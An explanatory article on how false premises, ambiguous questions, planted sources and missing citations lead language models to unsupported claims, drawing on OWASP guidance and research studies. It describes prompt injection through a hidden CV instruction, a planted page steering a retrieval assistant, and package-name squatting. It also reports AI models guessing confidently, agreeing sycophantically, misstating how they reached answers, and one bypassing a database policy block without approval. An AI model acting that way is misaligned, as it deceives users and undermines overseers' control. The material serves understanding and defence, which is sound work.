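# How false premises, ambiguous questions, weak sources and missing citations lead AI models to unsupported claims

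## What does it mean to induce an unsupported claim?

Language models are programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use them to answer questions on almost any subject. Some of their answers contain unsupported claims, which are statements presented as fact for which the model has no adequate evidence. Models can make such claims even in reply to a good question. To induce an unsupported claim is to make one more likely, on purpose or by accident, by building something untrue into a question, leaving the question vague, demanding a reference that may not exist, or writing a misleading page that the model later reads. Many people are exposed to these claims. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information.

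A model handles text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the model until it can estimate which token is likely to come next. To answer a question, the model treats the question as the text so far, picks a likely next token, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the model in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) as "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far". This procedure doesn't require the model to look anything up, and it can produce a correct fee or a made-up one in the same even tone. A model can also produce "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will do so when it should.

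### Answering from documents

The usual remedy is grounding, which means tying an answer to identified evidence, such as text the user supplied or documents the system fetched. The most common way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2024), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists RAG among the "core practices for grounding model outputs".

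Take an invented town council that puts an assistant on its website. The assistant answers residents' questions from 40 policy documents on bins, planning, parking and the like. Slides by the software company Timeplus break the RAG pipeline into ingesting documents, embedding them, storing the result, retrieving the best matches and generating an answer. For the council that comes to three stages:

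1. **Index.** Software cuts the 40 documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers arranged so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. A database stores the passages with their lists.
2. **Retrieve.** When a resident asks something, the same model turns the question into a list of numbers, *q*, and the database compares it with the list *d* of each passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖), which gets closer to 1 the more nearly the two lists point the same way. The system keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages, where *k* is a small number, say four.
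3. **Answer.** Software pastes those four passages into a prompt, together with the question and an instruction from the council's developers to answer from the passages. The language model then predicts tokens, exactly as before.

The search in the middle stage measures resemblance, and a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it or being true. A plain top-four search also always returns four passages, even if none of the 40 documents covers the point. In the last stage, the model is still predicting text, so having the right passage in the prompt makes the right answer much more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

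*LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, OWASP's guidance on false output, lists RAG as its first remedy. It recommends retrieving "relevant and verified information from trusted external databases", which requires someone to verify the information and vet the databases. Shao names conflicting sources and poisoned retrieval (documents planted for the system to find) as known weaknesses of RAG.

### Supported and true are different things

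Suppose the council's parking policy sets the price of a resident's permit at £60 a year. If the assistant retrieves that passage and answers "£60", the claim is supported and true. If the search misses the passage and the assistant answers "£60" anyway, perhaps because the figure is typical of British towns, the claim is true but unsupported, and the resident has no way to tell that it was a lucky guess. If a clerk mistyped the fee as £16 in the policy and the assistant repeats it, the claim is supported but false.

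This last combination has also occurred in practice. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, cited an April Fool's piece about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. Shao treats the episode as a hallucination, the usual research term for false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. But the summary did have a source, the April Fool's piece.

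*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes factuality, or correctness about the world, from faithfulness, or adherence to the input. If a model summarises an article on the approval of the first Ebola vaccine and writes that the regulator rejected it, the summary is unfaithful, and a reader can establish that from the article alone.

Most definitions of hallucination lean towards factuality all the same. Cossio reproduces a formal one from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let *f* be a function that assigns to every possible input *s* its one correct output, and let *h*[*i*] be the model after stage *i* of its training. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage, there is at least one input on which it departs from the correct output:

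∀*i* ∈ ℕ, ∃*s* ∈ *S* such that *h*[*i*](*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*)

This definition is convenient for proving theorems but awkward for judging a council's assistant, because it doesn't take evidence into account. A lucky guess passes because it matches the correct output. "I don't know" fails whenever the correct output is something else, so an honest abstention counts as the same error as an invented fee.

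Judging support instead of truth is practical because a person who doesn't know the answer can still do it by reading the documents. It also catches a lucky guess about the fee before the fee goes up and the guess becomes wrong. Support is harder to judge when there are no documents. A chatbot that names Paris as the capital of France from training alone is hardly making an unsupported claim, yet nobody can point to the text it learned this from. The distinction between supported and unsupported claims is clearest when someone can lay out all the evidence, as with the 40 documents.

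### Five questions about parking permits

The table shows five ways a question to the council's assistant can go wrong. In four of them the documents are sound. In the renewal case, somebody has uploaded a page to the consultation area of the council's website, where anyone may post, and the indexing software has added it as a forty-first document.

| Question | What the documents contain | A reply that goes wrong |
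|---|---|---|
| "When did the council stop charging pensioners for permits?" | Everyone pays. There is no exemption for pensioners. | "The charge for pensioners ended in April 2023." |
| "How much is a parking permit?" | A resident's permit is £60 a year. A visitor's permit is £3 a day. | "A permit costs £60." |
| "Can I use my permit on a hire car while mine is being repaired?" | Each permit covers one registration number. Nothing on temporary changes. | "Yes, for up to 14 days." |
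| "How do I renew my permit?" | The real policy: renew on the council's website, with no handling charge. The planted page: renew through a private website, for a £25 handling charge. | "Renew through the private website and pay the £25 charge." |
| "Which by-law sets the £35 penalty for an expired permit? Give the number and section." | The amount of the penalty, with no by-law number. | "By-law 14, section 3(b)." |

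The pensioner question has a false premise, which means it assumes something untrue. A sound reply would correct it. Asking for the price of "a parking permit" is ambiguous because the question has two reasonable readings with different answers. "£60" is in the documents, but nothing in them rules out that this resident was asking on behalf of a visiting sister. The assistant could give both prices or ask which permit the resident means.

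The hire car question has insufficient context, because the search will return a passage about permits and registration numbers that looks useful but doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The assistant should abstain. It should also abstain in part on the by-law, by giving the £35 and adding that the documents don't identify the by-law. "By-law 14, section 3(b)" is a fabricated citation if no such by-law exists. If By-law 14 does exist but regulates dogs in parks, it is a non-supporting citation, meaning a real reference that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. This is arguably worse, because a resident who checks only that the by-law exists will be reassured.

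The renewal question differs from the others. The resident asked a clear question with no false premise, and the assistant answered from a retrieved document, as its developers intended. The claim has support in the narrow sense, but that support is questionable because the real policy contradicts the claim and anyone could have posted the page.

### Who causes the failure, and who pays for it

Security researchers usually classify attacks by attacker. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, does this, and the OECD's summary of it lists the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of how the system learns. This approach fits only part of this subject, because a fraudster and a pensioner who misheard a neighbour can prompt the same wrong answer about pensioners. People can also write vague, under-specified or conflicting prompts without any ill will, and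 Shao, drawing on earlier work, notes that such prompts can raise the likelihood of hallucination.

| Who causes it | What they control | What they don't control | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker who writes the prompt | The wording, any pasted text, the number of attempts | The council's documents | People to whom the answer is passed on; the council's reputation |
| An attacker who writes the sources | One or more pages that the search may find | The question, which they have to anticipate | Residents who ask the question that the page was written for |
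| A careless user | The wording | The documents, and often their own mistaken assumption | The user, anyone who relies on the user, and the council |

An attacker who writes the prompt already knows that the answer is false, so the answer can do damage only if it ends up in a screenshot, a published article, or a system that acts on it automatically. OWASP's *LLM09*, the predecessor of the Misinformation entry, gives the example of a news organisation that relies heavily on a model to write articles. A malicious actor feeds the model misleading information, and the organisation's readers are deceived. An attacker who writes the sources a model uses has less to do, because the victims question the model themselves.

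Operators can be held liable even when there is no attacker. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, and the customer successfully sued the airline. OWASP uses this case to illustrate the risk. Under the heading "Unsupported Claims", it gives the example of ChatGPT inventing legal cases, which caused trouble in court. Invented cases can harm the court and the opposing party, even though neither used the chatbot.

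One of OWASP's attack scenarios doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. Attackers question popular coding assistants to find nonexistent software packages that the assistants often recommend. They then publish malicious packages under those names and wait for developers to install them. The attackers exploit a guess the model would have made anyway, without wording the victim's question or planting a source for the model to read.

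### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often group these ways of inducing unsupported claims with two better-known kinds of attack. One is prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, which exploits the fact that an application puts its developers' instructions and outside text into one prompt. David C describes a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may treat that line as a command. This can happen because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and predicts the next token from all of the text.

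The page planted on the council's website makes a false statement about how to renew a permit but contains no command. The assistant goes wrong by following its developers' instruction to answer from the documents. David C describes training models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like one, and marking outside text clearly as data. Both defences are sensible against the CV, but they don't help with the parking page, because its statement is still false even if everyone correctly recognises it as data. His broader advice, to use ordinary software to limit what the system can do, would at least contain the damage if the assistant could take payments.

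Jailbreaking has a different aim from inducing an unsupported claim. In a March 2024 post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept confusing the two (Willison, 2024). His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, describe jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, typically to get content that the developer has forbidden. An unsupported claim can concern a permitted subject such as parking fees, so a filter that looks for dangerous subjects would not catch "The charge for pensioners ended in April 2023."

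The borders between these terms are less firm than this suggests. Willison's test for prompt injection is whether the application combines trusted and untrusted text, and a RAG system does that with every page it retrieves, including planted ones. The parking page and the CV differ in whether their text works as an instruction. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* is broader still and covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways", which could include a question with a false premise. The Japanese translation of that entry, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, also classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which Willison objected to. The narrower meanings are more useful here because they separate problems that need different remedies.

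### How security guidance came to list the problem

OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models is a ranked list of risks that practitioners vote on. The first version, from 2023, ranked "Overreliance" ninth. OWASP described harm that occurs when a model presents erroneous information authoritatively and people or systems trust it without checking, and the name emphasized this trust.

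The 2025 list, which OWASP announced in November 2024, replaced this with "Misinformation". Qualys' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2024) describes the new entry as an expansion to address overreliance, but OWASP itself calls overreliance "a related issue" and starts with the model's output, specifically false or misleading information that appears credible. The output is a better starting point for developers, who can change what the council's assistant produces more easily than how much residents trust it. However, the definition still requires the information to be false or misleading, so it doesn't cover an unsupported guess that happens to be correct.

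The third version, OWASP (2026), came out in August 2026 and closes some of that gap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the Misinformation category now covers "incorrect, incomplete, unsupported, or misleading information", and its listed causes include ambiguous prompts as well as hallucination and biased data. The category also rose from ninth place to seventh.

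Misinformation rose because OWASP checked its vote against a record of incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, reports that the record held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Practitioners had ranked Misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. Invicti attributes the gap to teams still picturing a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window, when models now also call tools and authorise actions, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action with no person in between.

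That seems plausible, but the incident counts deserve some caution. Public databases record what people notice and report, and OWASP itself argues that they understate prompt injection, because teams work hard to block it and fewer clean exploits get through. Misinformation is also a broad category that includes errors from biased training data and hallucinations in response to sound questions, so its rank doesn't show how often a misleading question or a planted page was the cause.

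## Why does a model answer when it has no evidence?

Three of the council assistant's bad replies had no support in the documents: the date when pensioners stopped paying, the 14 days for a hire car and the by-law number. The questions made these replies more likely, but a model that reliably abstained without evidence would have given none of them. Much of this tendency to answer comes from how developers train and grade models.

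### Facts that follow no pattern

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. Pretraining produces a base model that predicts text. Developers then adjust the base model in post-training to behave like a helpful assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every document in the training data were true.

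Their proof connects generating statements with judging them. Suppose a judge sees a mix of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and has to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the judge, if a researcher counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that judges badly must then also generate badly:

(share of errors in what it generates) ≳ 2 × (share of statements it misjudges)

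The sign means "roughly at least". The full version subtracts two corrections. One is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining.

Models rarely misjudge spelling, because it follows patterns. A person's birthday could be any of 365 dates, and reading about other people doesn't help a model work out which. For arbitrary facts like birthdays or the by-law numbers of a small council, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

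Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucination is avoidable. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never hallucinate. This result and that of *Hallucination is Inevitable* can both hold, because the latter's definition counts an honest abstention as an error. The remaining question is why assistants so often answer when they could abstain.

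### What a guess is worth

Kalai and colleagues argue that models answer without evidence because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right. If two models have the same knowledge and only one abstains when unsure, the one that guesses will rank higher.

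Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies on a scale of 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that includes some made-up content.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is

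*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, which looks like a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 40% sure can then expect 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points from answering, so it should abstain. Ordinary grading would have paid it 0.4 points for the same guess.

| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
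|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows that an incentive exists, not how large its effect is. Benchmark scores shape a model only if developers use them to choose between versions or train on similar questions, and Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much developers do either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score replies during post-training. If a reward model scores confident detail above accuracy, training itself will reinforce detailed fabrications.

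Changing the scoring of a few tests may not be enough to stop models from guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, already deducts a point for each wrong answer, but recent models still guess on it. This fits the view of Kalai and colleagues that a few hallucination tests can't outweigh the many mainstream benchmarks that reward guessing.

### The pull towards agreement

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The language model therefore comes to reflect the raters' preferences. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Sharma and others, raters demonstrably prefer replies that agree with them.

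Even a weak preference can matter. If raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, a reward model that predicts their choices well will score agreeable replies slightly higher. Training will then push the language model to agree whenever doing so raises its score. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy.

The guessing incentive and sycophancy can lead to the same bad reply for different reasons. Guessing alone could explain "April 2023" if the council's documents didn't mention pensioners. But according to the documents, everyone pays. Sycophancy helps explain why a model might give a date anyway, since the resident evidently believes the charge ended.

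Training on human approval can also reduce false claims. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, presumably because raters recognise many of them and mark them down. It probably helps least when raters can't check a claim or when they share the user's mistake. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports that the model still sometimes contradicts its own stated belief when a user pushes it.

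### A default refusal that a familiar name can switch off

Incentives explain why a guess might be rewarded, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. A model processes text through layers of arithmetic, producing intermediate results called activations. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model that represents much of this activity with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, then altered features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

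Researchers tested a model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question to the assistant, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

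A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

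The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. It declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline the question about him too. So a question about an obscure detail of a famous person may be riskier than a question about someone unknown.

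*Do I Know This Entity?* supports the main idea using a different tool. It found internal directions that track whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Pushing activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about known subjects or invent attributes for unknown ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), on four Polish models, also measures familiarity with a name separately from the reliability of the answers.

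The account of Haiku is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are the successes. They had to alter features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The experiments are good evidence that such a switch exists in one model, but weaker evidence about how often it causes false answers.

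### When the prompt outweighs the picture

A missing fact can't explain every failure. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and the image showed the right answer. The researchers first asked how many objects a picture contained and kept the pictures that the model counted correctly. Then they overstated the number, for instance by asking the model to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three.

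When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, though they followed the number in the prompt in roughly 20–40% of cases. When it showed more than four, they followed the prompt in up to 80–90% of cases, even when its number was far off. One reply described fifty-nine cats in a picture that showed nine.

To find the cause, the researchers looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another. They replaced each head's output with an average value, which removes the head's information about the particular prompt, and measured how often the model changed its answer to the true count. They then switched off the most influential heads together. For comparison, they switched off the same number of random heads from the same layers.

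| Model | Heads switched off | Follows the prompt: before | After, random heads | After, chosen heads | Gives true count: before | After, chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Switching off these heads didn't harm ordinary counting, which improved by about four percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about one in the other models. When a prompt gave the wrong colour for an object, such as a purple banana, switching off the same heads cut the share of replies that went along with it from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

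Removing a few of the attention heads that carry out the copying brought back the true count, which is strong evidence that the false number was copied from the prompt. The most influential heads are in early layers, and the two models built on the same language model share half of their top ten. This suggests that the copying comes from the language component rather than from image processing. The result is therefore relevant to text-only assistants, though the experiment didn't test them.

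The models were sometimes unsure of the right count when they copied. Their confidence in the right count fell as the number of objects rose, and they tended to copy more when that confidence was lower. The correlation was moderate in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro (0.37 and 0.46) and slight in LLaVA-OneVision (0.1). All three models have about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and larger models may behave differently.

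### Does the model know that it lacks evidence?

One explanation for unsupported claims is that the model has no signal that evidence is missing. A competing explanation is that it has such a signal but answers anyway. A signal here means something researchers can detect, and it doesn't imply awareness. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because developers could train a model to act on a signal it already has, whereas a model without one needs an external check.

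Some evidence suggests that models have an internal signal of whether they know an answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and others, in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Haiku's default refusal is also such a signal. But the Karpathy error doesn't fit either account neatly, because Haiku had a signal and the signal was wrong. It responded to Karpathy's familiar name, when the question was about a paper.

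In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested a related distinction between lacking a fact and failing to use it. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time when they could choose only between names. For many of the wrong choices, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

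Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to shortcuts, in which an association frequent in the training data outweighs the detail that should decide the question. Their separate questions show that ignorance isn't the whole explanation. Their mathematical model is less persuasive because it assumes that once the choice is down to two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't affect which one is favoured. This comes close to assuming the error it is meant to explain, and a configuration that is wrong only 2.5% of the time is evidently using the decisive fact in most cases. The test also forced a choice between two names, so it doesn't show whether a model would have recognised that it should abstain.

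The most direct evidence that models answer even when they know they lack support comes from Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 5's training. Anthropic used an earlier Claude model to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes, and the clearest concerning pattern was confident answers that the model's own reasoning didn't support. In one episode, Opus 5 faced a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube. In its private reasoning, it guessed that the typical answer was B and settled on B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the edges, although its reasoning contained no such analysis.

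This is consistent with an incentive to guess, since correctly guessing B would earn full marks. Most of the cases were mathematical, though, and they come from training, where models face graded tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how often they occurred. When it monitored internal use after training, it found that fewer than 0.01% of completions were seriously misleading about how the model had reached an answer.

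Anthropic also looked for signals that don't appear in the reasoning text. It used a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). Training improves both until the rebuilt activation resembles the original. When Anthropic applied the tool to Opus 5, it repeatedly found that the model internally represented some invented facts as fabrications while producing them.

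If the readouts are right, the model had the information it needed to abstain. But this finding is one of six in a list, and it comes without a rate or a worked example. Anthropic chose the transcripts from those its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and most came from an early snapshot of Opus 5. A Claude-based investigator then searched them for internal content that the visible text contradicted or left out. The result can show that such cases occur, but not that they are typical.

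The tool's description of an activation can help rebuild that activation without being accurate, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that researchers have no ground truth to check the descriptions against. The component that writes the descriptions is itself a language model, so it could also produce unsupported claims. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post, claims that most of the tool's output is confabulated unless researchers change how training rewards it. The paper behind the post is still in preparation, so this claim deserves little weight for now.

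Another of Anthropic's readouts suggests that models do not always register when they invent something. After a policy block stopped Claude from deleting rows in a live database, Claude used a workaround without asking the user. The readouts suggested that, just before acting, Claude represented the user as having already approved, although the transcript contains no approval. An alarm that responded only to internal signs of fabrication would have missed this case, because Claude represented the approval as real.

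## What happens when the question contains something false?

A resident asks an AI assistant, "When did the council stop charging pensioners for permits?", but the council still charges them. The question contains what linguists call a presupposition, in this case that the charge ended. Any date the assistant gives would confirm that false assumption. Even "I don't know when the charge ended" would leave the resident believing that it did. Abstaining is the right reply when the documents don't contain the answer, but here the assistant has to tell the resident that pensioners still pay.

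People rarely argue for what they presuppose. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a false presupposition as a misconception that a patient "believes to be shared knowledge" with the clinician. A resident who wrote "I think pensioners park free, is that right?" would at least be asking the assistant to check, but in the question about the date, the resident asks only for a date.

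### Where the falsehood can sit

A falsehood can enter a question in several ways, and the model has to detect something different in each case. The council examples in this table are also invented.

| What is wrong | Example | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | "When did the council stop charging pensioners for permits?" | Everyone pays. |
| An invented term | "Does the Wexcombe exemption cover my second car?" | No exemption has that name. |
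| A falsehood that shows only after several steps | "Who proposed the free permits that began in the year the Mill Road car park opened?" | The car park opened in 2019, and the council introduced no free permits that year. |
| A meaningless question in expert vocabulary | "What shear tolerance should a permit have before the council amortises it across two bays?" | Permits have no shear tolerance, so no answer could be right. |

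Invented terms are easier for researchers to use than false facts, because checking a false fact requires someone to establish the truth first, and the truth may change. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025), a set of multi-step questions with false premises, gives the example of "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?", whose premise could become true later. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontics items, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist. Any substantive elaboration on those 45 is unsupported by design, so nobody has to judge whether it is right.

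### Famous myths and obscure ones

Models do well when the falsehood is well known. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports a test of models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths. The researchers presented each myth in two ways, one of them as a convinced believer would put it. Every model consistently rejected the misinformation, but the replies to the believer's wording were harder to read, and Claude Sonnet 4's replies suited only an academic audience.

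Zhu and colleagues found much less reassuring results for cancer questions. Three cancer physicians first rated answers to 25 questions from a patient support website, without knowing who or what had written each answer. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, and the licensed medical social workers who had answered on the website averaged 3.20. But the physicians noticed that the models often didn't correct patients' misconceptions. In the paper's leading example, somebody asks what to expect for their 70-year-old mother, who has advanced lymphoma and whose companions have told her that no treatment will be done at that stage. The model describes palliative care. That description may be accurate, but doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it, and the family might now not ask about treatment.

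To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues built a larger test:

1. They collected 994 cancer myths from public websites, each with a correction and a source.
2. For each myth, a language model wrote three patient questions that presupposed something false and included realistic personal details.
3. A model answered each question, and GPT-4o graded the answer. Fully correcting the presupposition earned 1, a partial or unclear correction earned 0, and missing it earned −1.
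4. The researchers kept the questions whose answers earned −1, about 1,700 in all. They chose 888 of these so that no type of misconception dominated, and physicians approved 585.

Zhu and colleagues ran this procedure three times, using GPT-4o, then Gemini-1.5-Pro, then Claude-3.5-Sonnet to write and answer the questions. Gemini-1.5-Pro fully corrected 27.2% of the false presuppositions in the final 585 questions, Claude-3.5-Sonnet 19.8%, GPT-4-Turbo 15.4% and GPT-4o 5.8%. MDAgents, a system in which models play doctors who confer with each other, fully corrected 2.2%. For the version of the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, and none corrected more than 43%.

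The test is hard by design because models had already failed almost every question in it. GPT-4o had written and failed about half of the candidate questions, which partly explains its 5.8%. On those questions, Gemini-1.5-Pro averaged 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1, so its full corrections slightly outnumbered its complete misses. The 43% ceiling is more informative because the researchers hadn't originally chosen the questions to make the newer models fail. It still doesn't estimate how often a model would fail an ordinary patient.

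Some of the presuppositions are also debatable. In one question, a family plans regular whole-body skin checks for a brother with melanoma and asks how often he should have them. The expected correction is that melanoma can also develop in places dermatologists don't usually examine, such as the eyes. That is useful, but the family hasn't obviously said anything false, and a reply that only recommended a sensible interval would not count as a full correction.

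### When the model already has the fact

Models can go along with a false premise even when they know the fact that contradicts it. *When helpfulness backfires* reports a test on 50 drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly. Each request wrongly assumed that the two names belonged to different drugs. (An invented example is a request for a notice telling patients to avoid paracetamol and take Panadol instead.) GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 complied all 50 times, and Llama3-8B complied 47 times. Llama3-70B refused most often, but only 21 times.

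The models in Hu and colleagues' test made a similar mistake when they picked the wrong scientist, even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In the medical case, the cause may be closer to sycophancy, since the user wants a document written and the model has to accept the falsehood to comply. In either case, training on more medical facts probably wouldn't help much, because the model already has the fact it needs.

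### One invented detail among real ones

A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot may include a mistake without asking about it. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with 300 simulated case descriptions that physicians had checked. Each contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The researchers gave the descriptions to six models and counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail.

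The rates ran from 50% to 82%. The abstract applies this range to every prompting method, but GPT-4o's rate fell to 23% when the prompt included a warning, so the range presumably describes the models without one. The models may have kept answering because the case descriptions also contained familiar material. The invented test appeared beside real symptoms and results, and the model had to interpret the patient's condition as a whole. By contrast, a user who asks which sport Michael Batkin plays is asking only about Batkin, and the unfamiliar name strengthened the "can't answer" features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment with case descriptions measured outputs, not activations. Length alone doesn't seem to make the invented test harder to notice, since the short descriptions led to slightly more hallucinations than wordier versions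 with the same medical content.

Omar and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Lowering the temperature made no significant difference, which makes sense. If the most likely continuation of a case description treats the invented test as real, a temperature of zero makes the model produce that continuation more consistently.

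### Does it matter how the false claim is presented?

A larger study from Mount Sinai, the New York health system where Omar and several of the same colleagues work, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. It used false claims from three sources: real hospital discharge notes in which physicians had inserted one false recommendation, health myths from Reddit, and simulated cases. *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt's news report on the study, says it covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, reports nine leading models and more than a million prompts, and doesn't explain the difference.

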